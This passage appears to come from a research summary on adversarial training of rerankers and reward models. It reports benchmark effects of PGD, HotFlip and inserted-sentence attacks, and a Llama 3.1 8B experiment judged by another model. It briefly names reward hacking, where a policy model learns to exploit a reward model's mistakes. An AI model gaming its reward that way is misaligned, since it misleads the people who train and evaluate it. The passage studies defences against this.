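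These methods did not reduce ordinary performance much, unlike TextGrad training on SST-2. PGD raised the reranker's average score on search benchmarks from 61.5 to 62.2 and left the reward model's accuracy at 63.3%. The combined method raised the reranker's score to 62.4 and lowered the reward model's accuracy to 62.9%.

A reward model can also come under attack in normal use, because the language model trained on its scores can learn to exploit its mistakes. Tamber and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with a standard reward model and, separately, with one from the combined method. A language model used as a judge preferred the second version's answers 46% of the time and the first version's 40% to 43% of the time, depending on the training settings. The gain is small but statistically significant. Because the combined method includes PGD, HotFlip and inserted sentences, the test doesn't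 show how much of the gain comes from the embedding perturbations.
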